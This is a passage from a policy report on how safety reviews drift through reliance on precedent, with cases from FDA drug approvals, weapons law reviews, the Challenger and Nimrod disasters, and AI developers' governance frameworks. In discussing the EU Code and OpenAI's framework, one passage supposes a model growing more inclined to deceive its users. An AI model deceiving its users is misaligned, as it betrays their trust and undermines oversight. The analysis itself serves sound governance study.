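The evidence of a change is better for new drugs as a whole. *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983-2018* (Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim, 2020) found that the share of approvals supported by at least two pivotal trials fell between the mid-1990s and the mid-2010s. Congress had explicitly allowed approval on one trial and created faster routes for serious diseases, which explains part of the fall. Companies were also developing more drugs for cancer and rare diseases, and some of these have effects large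 enough for a single trial to be convincing. Drift may also have contributed, but trial counts alone aren't enough to separate it from the other causes.

### What followed eteplirsen

A group of drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy shows more clearly how one exception can lead to others. Boys with this fatal disease make almost none of the muscle protein dystrophin. In 2016 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Sarepta Therapeutics' drug eteplirsen. Accelerated approval lets a company rely on a laboratory measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients, as long as it later runs a trial to confirm that benefit.

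The main study of eteplirsen had only 12 patients. In the data that supported approval, average dystrophin rose from 0.16% to 0.44% of the normal level. FDA reviewers did not think such a small increase was likely to help, but Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug center, overruled them. The commissioner, Robert Califf, let her decision stand. The agency published the internal dispute, so outsiders could see that this was an exception and argue about it.

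Three similar drugs followed. The FDA refused golodirsen in August 2019 because of safety concerns, but approved it that December after Sarepta appealed. It approved viltolarsen in 2020 and casimersen in 2021. The FDA based all three approvals on increases in dystrophin. This basis for approval had been bitterly disputed in 2016, but it became the usual one for this kind of drug.

Viltolarsen was approved after eteplirsen but on stronger evidence, since it raised dystrophin to almost 6% of normal, far more than eteplirsen had. But the main doubt about eteplirsen was whether small increases in dystrophin help patients at all, and the later approvals did not resolve it. By the end of 2025, the companies had reported that the confirmatory trials of all three later drugs missed their main goals. Those results don't prove that the drugs are useless, but they show the risk of relying repeatedly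 on a measure before anyone has confirmed that it predicts a benefit.

With Alzheimer's drugs, by contrast, the evidence improved despite a weak precedent, largely because the companies already had bigger trials under way. In 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to aducanumab because it removed amyloid plaques from the brain, although its two main trials had conflicting results and the agency's outside advisers had opposed approval. The FDA gave lecanemab accelerated approval on the same basis in January 2023, and full approval six months later, after a large trial showed that it modestly slowed patients' decline. The agency refused accelerated approval to a third drug, donanemab, because too few patients had taken it for a year, and approved it in 2024 based on a full trial.

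### One trial as the default

In early 2026 the FDA's leaders announced that a single pivotal trial, supported by other evidence, would become the default for new drugs. They argued that scientists now understand more about how drugs work, and that one well-designed trial can be more informative than two mediocre ones.

The second trial used to make it much less likely that an ineffective drug would pass by luck. If a drug does nothing and has a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit in any one trial, it would pass one trial 1 time in 40 but two independent trials only 1 time in 1,600 (0.025²). A single trial can give the same protection if regulators demand a much more extreme result, and laboratory evidence or data on related drugs can make up part of the difference. That protection therefore depends heavily on how strict reviewers are about the supporting evidence.

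This is a deliberate revision rather than drift, but it also changes what later companies have to argue. A company with one trial used to have to justify an exception, and often looked to earlier approvals for a reason. Now one trial is the default, and the FDA needs a reason to ask for a second.

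## What do military and space-flight records show about old approvals and repeated exceptions?

Military lawyers also judge new weapons by their similarity to accepted ones, but they publish very few of their decisions. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, a member country that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The treaty doesn't prescribe a method or require countries to publish the result.

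The United States never ratified the treaty, but its Defense Department has required legal reviews of new weapons since 1974. Reviewers ask whether a specific rule bans the weapon, whether soldiers can aim it at a military target, and whether it would cause unnecessary suffering. Nobody can measure unnecessary suffering directly, so a lawyer is likely to ask whether the new weapon causes worse wounds than weapons armies already use.

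### A bullet with a hole in its tip

W. Hays Parks, a lawyer for the US Army, reasoned this way in a 1990 memorandum on whether snipers could use a rifle bullet called the MatchKing. The manufacturer had introduced it in the 1950s for competitive shooting (Parks, 2012, *Military Sniper Combat Use of Open Tip Match Ammunition*), and called it a "hollow point" because it has a tiny opening at its tip. The Hague Declaration of 1899 forbids bullets that expand or flatten easily in the human body, and many people assumed that it banned every hollow point. Parks objected in Small Arms Defense Journal that the declaration never uses that term and that a bullet should be judged by how it behaves in soft tissue.

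He explained in his memorandum that the manufacturer wraps the MatchKing's metal jacket around the lead core from base to tip, which makes the bullet more accurate at long range and leaves a small hole at the front. The hole was not designed to make the bullet expand. He also cited tests in material resembling human tissue. The MatchKing sometimes broke up, but so did ordinary military bullets, and some foreign-made ones broke up sooner and caused worse wounds.

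Parks also considered alternatives. According to a copy of the memorandum on the website Long Range Hunting, testers had tried closing the hole, but this made the bullet less accurate. Other competition bullets were sometimes nearly as good, but their quality varied from batch to batch. Parks concluded that the MatchKing was lawful because its wounds resembled those of ordinary military bullets at the same range, and because an accurate bullet is less likely to hit the wrong person.

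This is a fairly good argument by analogy. Parks identified the relevant similarity, cited tests of it, and explained why the most visible difference did not matter. The declaration gives, as an example of a banned bullet, one whose jacket does not entirely cover the core. Read literally, that would ban the bullet Parks was reviewing, but it would also ban ordinary military bullets, which usually leave some lead exposed at the base.

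The comparison still can't show that ordinary bullets are acceptable. Parks told Hausman, a firearms journalist, about a similar argument over the M16 rifle, whose small, fast bullet had a reputation for causing terrible wounds. An international working group began with representatives from more than 30 countries but soon shrank to Sweden and the United States. The group agreed that the wounds were no worse than those from other military small arms of the time, so the bullet needed no new restrictions.

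The MatchKing's approval also came to cover more than the original request. According to slides published by NDIA, a defense industry association, that request was for competition only, and Parks added to his approval that a request for combat use would probably succeed. The approval first covered one size of rifle cartridge and later extended to others. Combat use got its own analysis, but a different cartridge can fire a bullet at a different speed, which affects whether it breaks up. The original tests therefore don't show whether each later bullet called "open tip match" would break up.

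Only a handful of American weapons reviews are public. The Army's legal journal printed one on laser weapons in 1988 and one on combat shotguns in 1997. In the laser review, Army lawyers reasoned that blinding a soldier was no worse than the other injuries soldiers could lawfully suffer in battle. In 1995, governments agreed on a treaty banning lasers designed to blind people permanently. They evidently thought blindness differed from other wounds in an important way, which the lawyers had missed when they compared lasers with existing weapons. Because most countries publish no reviews, outsiders can't tell how often lawyers refuse a weapon or whether they have become more lenient.

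### Autonomous weapons that skip senior review

American rules on autonomous weapons use likeness in another way, by exempting whole categories from an extra review. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator after activation. Three senior officials must normally approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military puts it into use. Four kinds of weapon don't need this senior review:

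- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected;
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against attacks that are very fast or very numerous;
- supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as some kinds of electronic jamming.

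The two defensive exemptions cover only weapons that target objects rather than people and that an operator can stop. The older exempt categories closely match weapons that the military had used for decades. For example, the Phalanx, a gun that tracks and shoots at incoming missiles, has been on Navy ships since 1980. The directive doesn't say that it exempts these categories because they resemble accepted weapons.

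A category of weapons can still be dangerous after long use. Patriot missile batteries, which also defend against fast attacks, shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people. Exempt weapons therefore still have to pass ordinary testing and legal review.

The original version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) exempted the defense of staffed bases and of vehicles with people aboard. The 2023 version added the defense of uncrewed vehicles and allowed the weapon to be somewhere other than the base it protects. Officials made these changes openly and deliberately, so they were not drift, but they show how an exemption for familiar weapons can expand to cover less familiar ones.

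The directive's rule for modified weapons is stricter than the device rules that allow long chains of predicates. A modified weapon needs a new senior review if it differs substantially from the approved one in any of these respects, so that it falls outside the scope of the original approval:

- its algorithms;
- its missions;
- the environments where it will operate;
- its targets;
- the countermeasures that commanders expect from an enemy.

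If officials apply this rule as written, a small modification that skips senior review does not extend the approval, so the next modification still has to fall within what the senior officials originally accepted. But the directive doesn't define "substantially". Officials must also document their reasons for treating a weapon as exempt, but that requirement doesn't mention decisions that an earlier approval covers a modified weapon. These decisions are the most likely to drift, and a later reviewer would need a record of them.

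The directive sets up a working group that can advise on whether a weapon needs senior review. The defense analyst Paul Scharre (2023) described giving this advice as one of the group's main purposes. But the directive calls for the advice only when a military service or agency asks for it.

In 2019, when the policy was seven years old, a defense spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review (Breaking Defense, 2023). The military may not have proposed a weapon that needed review, or it may have steered its designs into the exempt categories. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized another way to avoid review, a waiver that the deputy secretary of defense can grant for "urgent military need".

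Congress has since required an annual report to its defense committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, due through 2029, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). AGORA, a database of AI laws, says the Pentagon must also notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days, giving the reasons and expected duration. The committees should therefore be able to see a series of waivers for similar weapons, though the public may not.

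These rules may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that the 90-day deadline left little time to analyze the risks to American troops and foreign civilians. That month, the Senate Armed Services Committee instead approved a draft law that would write the existing review process into statute (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

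The Pentagon has begun to collect safety precedents for counter-drone weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a task force the repository for "common hazard assessments" and "approved mitigation measures" in safety reviews, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. A shared file can spare reviewers from repeatedly analyzing the same explosive or radio hazard, but it can also spread a mistake in one assessment to every weapon that relies on that assessment.

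*Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a later version of the order, which requires officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. Delay does harm if a drone attacks an undefended base, but reviewers will have a strong reason to approve requests if their refusals get reported and their doubtful approvals don't.

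### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The weapons reviewers compared one product with another, whereas NASA engineers in the years before the Challenger disaster mainly used the space shuttle's own earlier flights as evidence that the next one would be safe. Diane Vaughan reconstructed the engineers' decisions in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and based her idea of the normalization of deviance on them.

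The shuttle's two booster rockets were made of stacked steel segments, with two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealing each joint. The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had based the joint on that of the Titan III rocket, which had a good record with only one ring. The second ring was meant to make the shuttle's joint safer. Engineers expected hot gas would never touch the rings and pressure at ignition would squeeze the joint tighter.

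A 1977 test showed that the joint opened slightly instead. Some NASA engineers wanted a new design, but after more tests and some adjustments, NASA and Thiokol agreed that the joint was good enough to fly. The rings later began to come back from flights damaged.

| Date | What engineers found | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a main ring | Kept flying after tests showed that a ring could seal with 0.095 inches missing |
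| December 1982 | The second ring might not seal if the joint opened | Stopped counting it as a reliable backup, then waived the requirement for one |
| February 1984 | More rings were damaged | Accepted a calculation that damage would not exceed 0.090 inches |
| January 1985 | Gas had passed the main ring in two joints after the coldest launch so far | Accepted Thiokol's judgment that this was undesirable but acceptable |
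| April 1985 | Gas had burned through a main ring in a nozzle joint and damaged the backup | Restricted further launches in July, then waived the restriction for every later flight |

Vaughan found that engineers repeatedly saw a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, studied it, and decided that the risk was acceptable. The shuttle then flew, and its safe return became part of the evidence for the next decision. Engineers originally expected the rings to suffer no damage. After 1981, they asked how much damage a ring could survive, and later whether new damage was within their "experience base".

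The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission investigating the accident, attacked this reasoning. On one flight, gas had eroded a ring to a third of the depth at which it would fail, and NASA called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the design allowed for no erosion, so any erosion was a sign that engineers did not understand the joint. Likewise, a bridge that cracks a third of the way through under its normal load does not have a safety factor of three.

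On the evening of January 27, 1986, forecasters expected freezing weather for the next morning's launch. Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the rings were at least 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. They feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal. NASA managers objected that the company had never proposed such a limit, and that gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F.

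The engineers' own earlier approvals weakened their argument. Thiokol had studied the January 1985 damage, recognized that cold might have contributed, and still recommended flying. To stop the launch, its engineers had to explain why a kind of damage they had repeatedly accepted was now too dangerous.

They also looked mainly at flights with damaged rings, which made the effect of temperature hard to see. If they had included the undamaged flights, they would have noticed that all four launches below 65°F had damaged at least one joint between segments, compared with three of the roughly 20 warmer launches. After a private discussion, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers and approved the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard.

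### Culture or power?

Vaughan argued that the managers did not knowingly risk the crew's lives. They followed NASA's procedures, and most engineers shared their view of the joint for years. Pressure to keep to the launch schedule influenced what the managers considered reasonable, and senior officials received only a condensed version of the problem in the formal reviews.

The main criticism of this explanation is that it excuses people who used their authority to override a warning. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that Vaughan had put too much weight on culture and too little on power. NASA was Thiokol's customer, and NASA's managers made their displeasure obvious. A senior Thiokol executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Six months earlier, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly had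 warned his superiors in writing that the joint could cause a catastrophe with loss of life.

Perrow's criticism is persuasive about the evening before the launch, when the engineers who knew most about the O-rings did not regard the risk as normal. Vaughan's account better explains the earlier years, when engineers and managers mostly agreed. The two explanations are compatible, because a manager who wants to overrule an objection can cite the many earlier approvals.

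The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 supports Vaughan's account, since a similar pattern appeared under different managers. NASA's requirements said that no debris should hit the shuttle during launch. But pieces of insulating foam fell off the fuel tank on many flights, and managers came to treat the damage as routine maintenance. In October 2002 a large piece struck a booster, and NASA flew again before fixing the problem. On the second flight after that strike, foam broke a hole in Columbia's wing, and the crew of seven died during reentry. The accident investigators, who consulted Vaughan, explicitly compared the accident with the loss of Challenger.

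### Expired certifications in the US Navy

Before two collisions in 2017, the Navy's problem was with crew training and certification, not comparisons between products. Crews had to demonstrate skills such as seamanship and air defense, and their certifications expired after a set period. Ships based in the United States had time set aside for training, but those based in Japan were almost always in demand, so their crews trained when they could.

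The Government Accountability Office found that the share of warfare certifications that had expired for cruisers and destroyers based in Japan rose from 7% in 2015 to 37% by June 2017. More than two thirds of those expired certifications had been out of date for at least five months. The Navy let the ships keep sailing under plans meant to reduce the risk until the crews could catch up. Commanders approved these plans so regularly that operating under an exception became normal.

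The destroyer Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan in June 2017, killing seven sailors. In August the destroyer John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, killing ten. A Navy review later that year concluded that risks in the western Pacific "accumulated over time and did so insidiously".

The expired certifications don't fully explain the collisions. On the McCain, sailors misunderstood a new steering system and thought they had lost control of the ship. Some had come from a ship with different equipment. Better training might have prevented this, but a current certification would not necessarily have tested for that mistake. The 37% figure is better evidence that the Navy had stopped enforcing its own standard than that any one expired certification caused a death.

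The increase is also one of the clearest measurements of drift in any field, because the written standard did not change and the number of exceptions, counted at two dates, rose fivefold. An ethics board or an AI company could produce the same kind of figure by recording how often it waives each requirement.

### An old aircraft that everyone thought was safe

On September 2, 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in midair, then exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot air duct.

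The danger had built up through separate modifications. The aircraft entered service in 1969 with one hot duct near its fuel system, and engineers added another in about 1979. In 1982, during the Falklands War, they hurriedly installed midair refueling equipment, which created new ways for fuel to overflow or leak. Each change met a real need, but nobody adequately examined how the combination could start a fire.

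Between 2002 and 2005 the Ministry of Defence and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared a safety case for the Nimrod that should have uncovered the danger. Haddon-Cave found that most of those involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for about 30 years. They treated the work as documenting what they thought they already knew.

When BAE Systems presented its work as finished, 40% of the hazards were still open and another 30% were unclassified. The company did not make this clear to its customer, and neither the ministry's project team nor its independent adviser checked carefully enough to notice. Haddon-Cave put the failure down partly to a shared assumption, which made a thorough check seem unnecessary, but he also criticized all three organizations and named individuals.

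The aircraft's record was also weaker evidence than it seemed. A record without accidents can't rule out a rare one, and the early years covered a Nimrod without the second duct or the refueling equipment. By 2006 the aircraft was much older and refueled in midair far more often. The safety case had the right form, but its conclusion relied on the aircraft's reputation even though the aircraft had changed.

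### Comparisons and exceptions

The MatchKing memorandum is the clearest example of argument by analogy in these records. Parks named a reference case and compared the two bullets' effects, so a critic could dispute the tests or the choice of comparison. The exemptions in Directive 3000.09 rely on a broader resemblance between categories. This is harder to check because a new weapon can fit the description of an old category but use quite different software.

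The Navy's certifications are the clearest example of tolerated exceptions. A ship could sail with expired certificates because commanders needed it and other ships had done the same. No officer had to argue that an uncertified crew was as good as a certified one. This sort of precedent can spread without any argument about safety, so better rules for choosing reference cases would not have helped. The Navy needed a limit on how many certificates could lapse and for how long.

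The Challenger case involved both reliance on an older system and repeated exceptions. Thiokol at first based its confidence on the Titan rocket, and NASA later granted exceptions and treated the flights that followed as reference cases. This combination may be the most dangerous, because each exception produces the evidence for the next one. The Nimrod's reviewers did something similar when they relied on its long service record instead of analyzing the aircraft as it was at the time.

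These differences affect how easily an outsider can detect a problem. Auditors can count expired certificates or waived launch restrictions, but they can't easily find hazards that a review team overlooked because it felt sure of the answer. That is why the Nimrod's problem went unnoticed while its documents looked complete.

### The trouble with studying only disasters

The Challenger, Columbia and Nimrod accidents and the Navy collisions are well documented because people died and governments investigated. Investigators have far less reason to reconstruct ten years of decisions at an organization that had no accident. A reader who knows only the disasters will therefore overestimate how often drifting standards lead to disaster.

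Suppose that standards have drifted at 200 of 1,000 organizations. Over some period, 20 of those 200 (10%) have a disaster, as do 8 of the other 800 (1%). Investigators would find drift in 71% of the disasters (20 of 28), even though 90% of the organizations with drift had no disaster. Drift makes a disaster ten times as likely in this example, so finding it is a reason to worry but not enough to predict a disaster.

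Hindsight adds to the problem. After Challenger, people knew which of the shuttle's accepted anomalies had been fatal. NASA's managers had accepted many others that never hurt anyone, and some of those decisions were probably sensible. Similarly, most of the cruisers and destroyers based in Japan had no serious accident in 2017, although expired certifications were common among them.

The absence of a disaster can also mislead people, by making drift look harmless. Someone who studied the shuttle's joints in December 1985 could have classified them as a harmless exception that had lasted for years. Drift can also cause smaller harms that nobody traces back to it, such as injuries or expensive repairs.

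Thiokol's engineers made a related mistake when they concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings. The solution to both mistakes is to include the cases where nothing went wrong. The larger study of device recalls did this by starting with cleared devices rather than failed ones. Researchers could do the same with ships by comparing accident rates for crews with current and expired certifications.

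Liang reported that the Senate committee's draft law would create a repository of autonomous weapons' failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Near misses are much more common than disasters, so they would reveal problems sooner. But to learn whether exceptions are dangerous, researchers would also need a list of the weapons that received waivers and then worked as intended.

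## Where do AI safety reviews rely on earlier approvals?

Among AI companies, Google has described its use of precedent especially plainly. In 2018 it announced a set of AI Principles, which included aims such as avoiding unfair bias and named kinds of technology it would not build. It then set up a process for checking new projects against them. According to a one-page summary, Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, reviewers apply precedents in a way "similar to a case law process". A review has four parts:

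- **Intake:** any team can ask for advice, and reviewers also look through new research papers and product ideas. They pick out the principles that apply.
- **Analysis:** reviewers weigh the likely benefits and harms, apply precedents, and consult specialists in areas such as privacy and security.
- **Decision:** reviewers decide whether Google should pursue the project. If it might affect several products, a council of senior executives decides. The decision can become a new precedent.
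- **Adjustment:** reviewers recommend tests and safeguards, sometimes after talking to outside experts, and the team changes the project.

The summary's example of a precedent is Google's approach to facial recognition. Six months after announcing the principles, Google reported that it was holding back a general-purpose facial recognition service until it had worked through "important technology and policy questions". Because this precedent is a decision to wait, reviewers can ask whether a new project looks more like facial recognition or something the company allowed, a comparison they couldn't make with a file of approvals alone.

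Google had completed more than 100 reviews by then, or about four a week. Most of the projects complied with the principles. In 2022 the central review team carried out hundreds more, according to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022). The conversational model LaMDA went through 11 separate reviews. Reviewers therefore had plenty of past cases to draw on, but these figures don't measure how often they used a past case to decide a new one.

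Some of the reference cases were fictional. Employees on a six-month ethics fellowship wrote scenarios about problems such as deepfakes and misinformation, and reviewers used them alongside real case studies. An invented case can help reviewers consider a danger before any product has posed it, but they can't learn from it what happened after an approval.

### How Google relaxed one restriction

A case study in the 2022 report describes how Google loosened a restriction in stages. Google had developed Parti and Imagen, two programs that make pictures from written descriptions. Reviewers foresaw deepfakes, violent images and pornography, so Google at first blocked all pictures of people, even in internal tests. Testers were disappointed, especially because other companies' image generators could depict people.

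Researchers then generated 20,000 artificial faces and checked whether existing software could recognize the photorealistic ones. The software worked well, and they began to allow pictures of people as long as no face looked real. Google still declined to release Imagen to the public. Its own tests had found, among other problems, that the program tended to draw people with lighter skin.

Competitors' products created pressure to relax the ban, but the researchers did not treat those products as proof that relaxing it was safe. They tested for one of the dangers that had led to the ban and kept a restriction that matched the result. A judge does something similar when distinguishing an earlier case. The decision could still mislead a later team that remembers that Google lets image generators depict people but forgets the rule about faces.

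Precedent had a less obvious influence on Google's promise not to build surveillance tools that violate "internationally accepted norms". In 2022 the company's reviewers were developing guidelines for applying this promise, based partly on trends in their library of past cases. According to the report, norms were shifting quickly and governments sometimes looked to private companies for precedents. If so, Google's approvals could help shape the norms it would use to judge later projects. Its reviewers tried to limit this problem by consulting outside human rights experts, who helped identify minimum conditions such as necessity and proportionality.

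Google moved the review team into its compliance office in 2022. The one-page summary is undated and the longer report is four years old, so neither shows whether reviewers still work this way.

### The EU's safe reference models

The European Union has written reliance on earlier approvals into its rules for the most capable AI models. The AI Act requires their developers to manage systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that the models' advanced abilities make possible. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code published on July 10, 2025. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

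The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behavior.

Before releasing a model, a developer must identify and analyze its risks, decide whether they are acceptable, and add safeguards if they are not. Appendix 2 of the chapter reduces some of the developer's duties if the new model resembles an earlier one, called a safe reference model. A model can serve as a reference if it meets three conditions:

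1. The developer has put it through the full assessment, found its risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. A model that was on the market before the Code's publication does not need to have done this.
2. The developer knows enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models.
3. The developer has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

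The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three more:

1. The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way for the harm to come about.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant quick tests, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer can disregard minor gains in ability that do not materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and has no other reason to think it is greater.

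Developers must also leave a safety margin for measurement errors and for gaps in what they know about the reference model. They compare the models separately for each risk, so a model can be similar to its predecessor on one risk but not on another.

The hypothetical October model would not qualify for most of the exemptions. Its higher score on the weapons tests rules out the exemption for weapons risk, unless the company can show that the increase is too small to matter. Its ability to work alone for hours creates new ways for people to lose control of it, and probably new ways to use it in a cyberattack. It might still qualify for the manipulation exemption if nothing relevant to that risk had changed. A board that judged the two models "comparable" overall would have missed these differences between risks.

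Because of the condition on test scores, the exemption will also seldom help with a company's most powerful new release. It suits a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model, or an update that corrects faults. But if two models both answer nearly every question on a quick test correctly, the newer one may be considerably more capable without scoring any higher.

### Which duties fall away

The exemption mainly reduces scrutiny from outside the company.

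| Usual duty | What changes for a similar model |
|---|---|
| Have independent experts evaluate the model, in addition to the company's own tests | Not required for the risk on which the models are similar |
| After release, give independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards | Not required for that risk |
| Update the report on a top model at least every six months | Not required if the model is similar for every identified risk |
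| Publish a summary of the model's report, where this helps to assess or reduce risk | Not required |
| Publish a summary of the company's safety framework, where this helps to assess or reduce risk | Not required if all the company's models qualify |

The developer still has to run its own evaluations and explain to the AI Office why both models meet the conditions. The public may not see that argument, because a developer that claims the models are similar doesn't have to publish a summary. It can also skip independent evaluations, so nobody outside the company has to test whether the two models are alike before the new one goes on sale.

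The exemption could save substantial time. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations of a systemic risk, and companies may also need time to find qualified evaluators and agree on how to protect confidential information. However, independent evaluators can work alongside the company's own team, so the exemption does not necessarily bring a release forward by a month.

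### Can an excused model become the next reference?

Suppose a company compares model B with model A and skips the independent evaluation. The Code doesn't explicitly forbid the company from later comparing model C with model B. If the Code allows this, minor gains in ability could add up over a long chain of models, as small differences can between a medical device and its distant predicates.

A reference model released after the Code must have "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process". The company could argue that the full process means whatever the Code required for the model in question, so model B completed it even though the Code waived the independent evaluation.

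This argument is hard to reconcile with another passage, which says that if a reference model loses its status, the company may have to complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment for the model that relied on it. The skipped steps are evidently part of the full assessment, which implies that model B had not completed it. The better reading is therefore that model B can't serve as a reference until independent experts have evaluated it, and that the company must compare model C with model A instead.

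This reading would prevent a long chain of comparisons, but the baseline could still move, because a more capable model can become the reference for other models once a company has fully assessed it and accepted its risks. The company would at least have to defend the increase in risk directly, rather than as a small step from the last release. The Code only implies this restriction, so it would be useful for the AI Office to state it clearly.

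### Models older than the Code

The Code is much clearer about older models, and lets one that was on the market before July 10, 2025 serve as a reference even if it never went through the Code's full assessment. The closest parallel is 510(k) clearance, which lets new medical devices be compared with devices from before 1976 that were never reviewed.

The other two conditions still apply to older models. A company can't use one if it has reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable. It also can't easily use a competitor's model. The Code presumes that a company knows enough about someone else's model only if it has everything needed for a full assessment, including the model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Without that access, a company would have to show in some other way that it knew enough.

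Old reference models should also become less useful over time. A medical device can improve on its predicate and still qualify, but an AI model qualifies only if it is not materially more capable than its reference in ways that affect risk. As new models become more capable, models from before July 2025 will be suitable references for only the weaker new ones.

### When a reference model loses its status

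If an accident or a new test gives a company reason to think that a reference model was never safe enough, the company has six months to find another suitable reference for each model that relied on it, or to complete the steps it skipped for that model. The later model can stay on the market in the meantime.

A company might replace the later model before the six-month deadline. But the deadline applies only to the exemption. If the company finds the later model's own risks unacceptable, it must take measures such as restricting the model, withdrawing it or adding safeguards.

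The Code also requires companies to consider what they know about similar models when they list a new model's risks. A serious incident or near miss involving a similar model can be grounds for updating the report on a model that has caused no trouble itself. A company that has told the AI Office that two models are alike would find it hard to argue later that an accident with one has no bearing on the other.

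A separate exemption in the European Commission's Code depends on which models are freely available, whether or not anyone has approved them. Companies don't have to follow the security rules, which protect models from theft, for a model that is less capable than one the public can already download. A thief would gain little from stealing such a model. This reasoning concerns marginal risk and doesn't establish that the downloadable model is safe. As downloadable models improve, more models will qualify for the exemption even if no one revises it.

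### What OpenAI compares with what

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published on May 28, explains how the company meets the EU's Code and a Californian law on advanced AI. It adopts the Code's exemption from six-monthly updates. OpenAI will decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and won't consider an update necessary if the model is similarly safe or safer under Appendix 2.

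OpenAI describes another exemption a little more loosely than the Code does. The Code lets a company skip an update if the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances have not changed" since its last report. Propensities are a model's behavioral tendencies, and affordances are what its circumstances let it do, such as use certain tools. OpenAI mentions only capabilities, and only whether they have "materially changed". If a model became more inclined to deceive its users but no more capable, the Code's wording would require an update, while OpenAI's might not.

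The difference may not matter much in practice. OpenAI also promises an update if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, and a greater tendency to deceive could well give it such grounds. The framework is a public summary of a longer document, which may follow the Code more closely.

OpenAI may also run what it calls "light touch" evaluations, for example when it releases an updated model, to check whether it needs more safeguards or a new report. If the results are reassuring, the earlier full assessment continues to cover the updated model. The earlier assessment then serves as a precedent, even if the product keeps its name and nobody thinks of the update as a new case.

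OpenAI's exemption refers to changes since the last update of the report, which makes it harder for a series of small updates to add up unnoticed. The framework does not specify which earlier version the light evaluations should use as a baseline.

OpenAI uses a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, to define a dangerous level of help with biological or chemical weapons. A model reaches the middle of three risk tiers if, compared with those tools, it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so the baseline predates widely used AI chatbots. If OpenAI instead compared each model with the tools of its own day, a model that could teach a novice to make a weapon might appear to add little, because the previous year's model could nearly do the same.

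The same framework uses moving baselines elsewhere. A model belongs in the lowest tier for weapons if it offers minimal advantage over public information or search engines, or gives only minor help to experts. The lowest tier for cyberattacks includes help equivalent to "publicly available resources". Public resources now include other AI models, so a model can give more help than before and still fit these descriptions. For weapons, the middle tier should limit this because its definition is fixed. A model that greatly helps novices meets that definition regardless of what the public can already find.

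OpenAI treats the result of a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may find better ways to draw out its abilities. This is sensible, but it makes comparisons between models less reliable. Two models with the same score have the same lower bound, but the newer one may have more undiscovered abilities.

### Anthropic's threshold for a new analysis

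Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from July 2026, requires a separate analysis if a model is "significantly more capable" than all those the company has already analyzed. Similar models can share an analysis.

Grouping models can avoid a lot of repetition. If a company sells the same model at three speeds, three nearly identical risk analyses would waste reviewers' time and might hide an important difference. Comparing a new model with every model already analyzed is also safer than comparing it with only the latest release, because small improvements will eventually add up to a significant one.

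That protection depends on which models the company counts as analyzed. Suppose a company fully analyzes a model with a capability score of 100 and treats a ten-point gain as significant. If it then releases models scoring 106 and 112, the second would need a new analysis because it is twelve points above the first model analyzed. But if the company groups the 106 model with the original and counts it as analyzed too, the 112 model is only six points ahead and would not need one. A company could avoid this by measuring every gain from the last model whose risks it examined in detail.

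### Comparison inside a safety case

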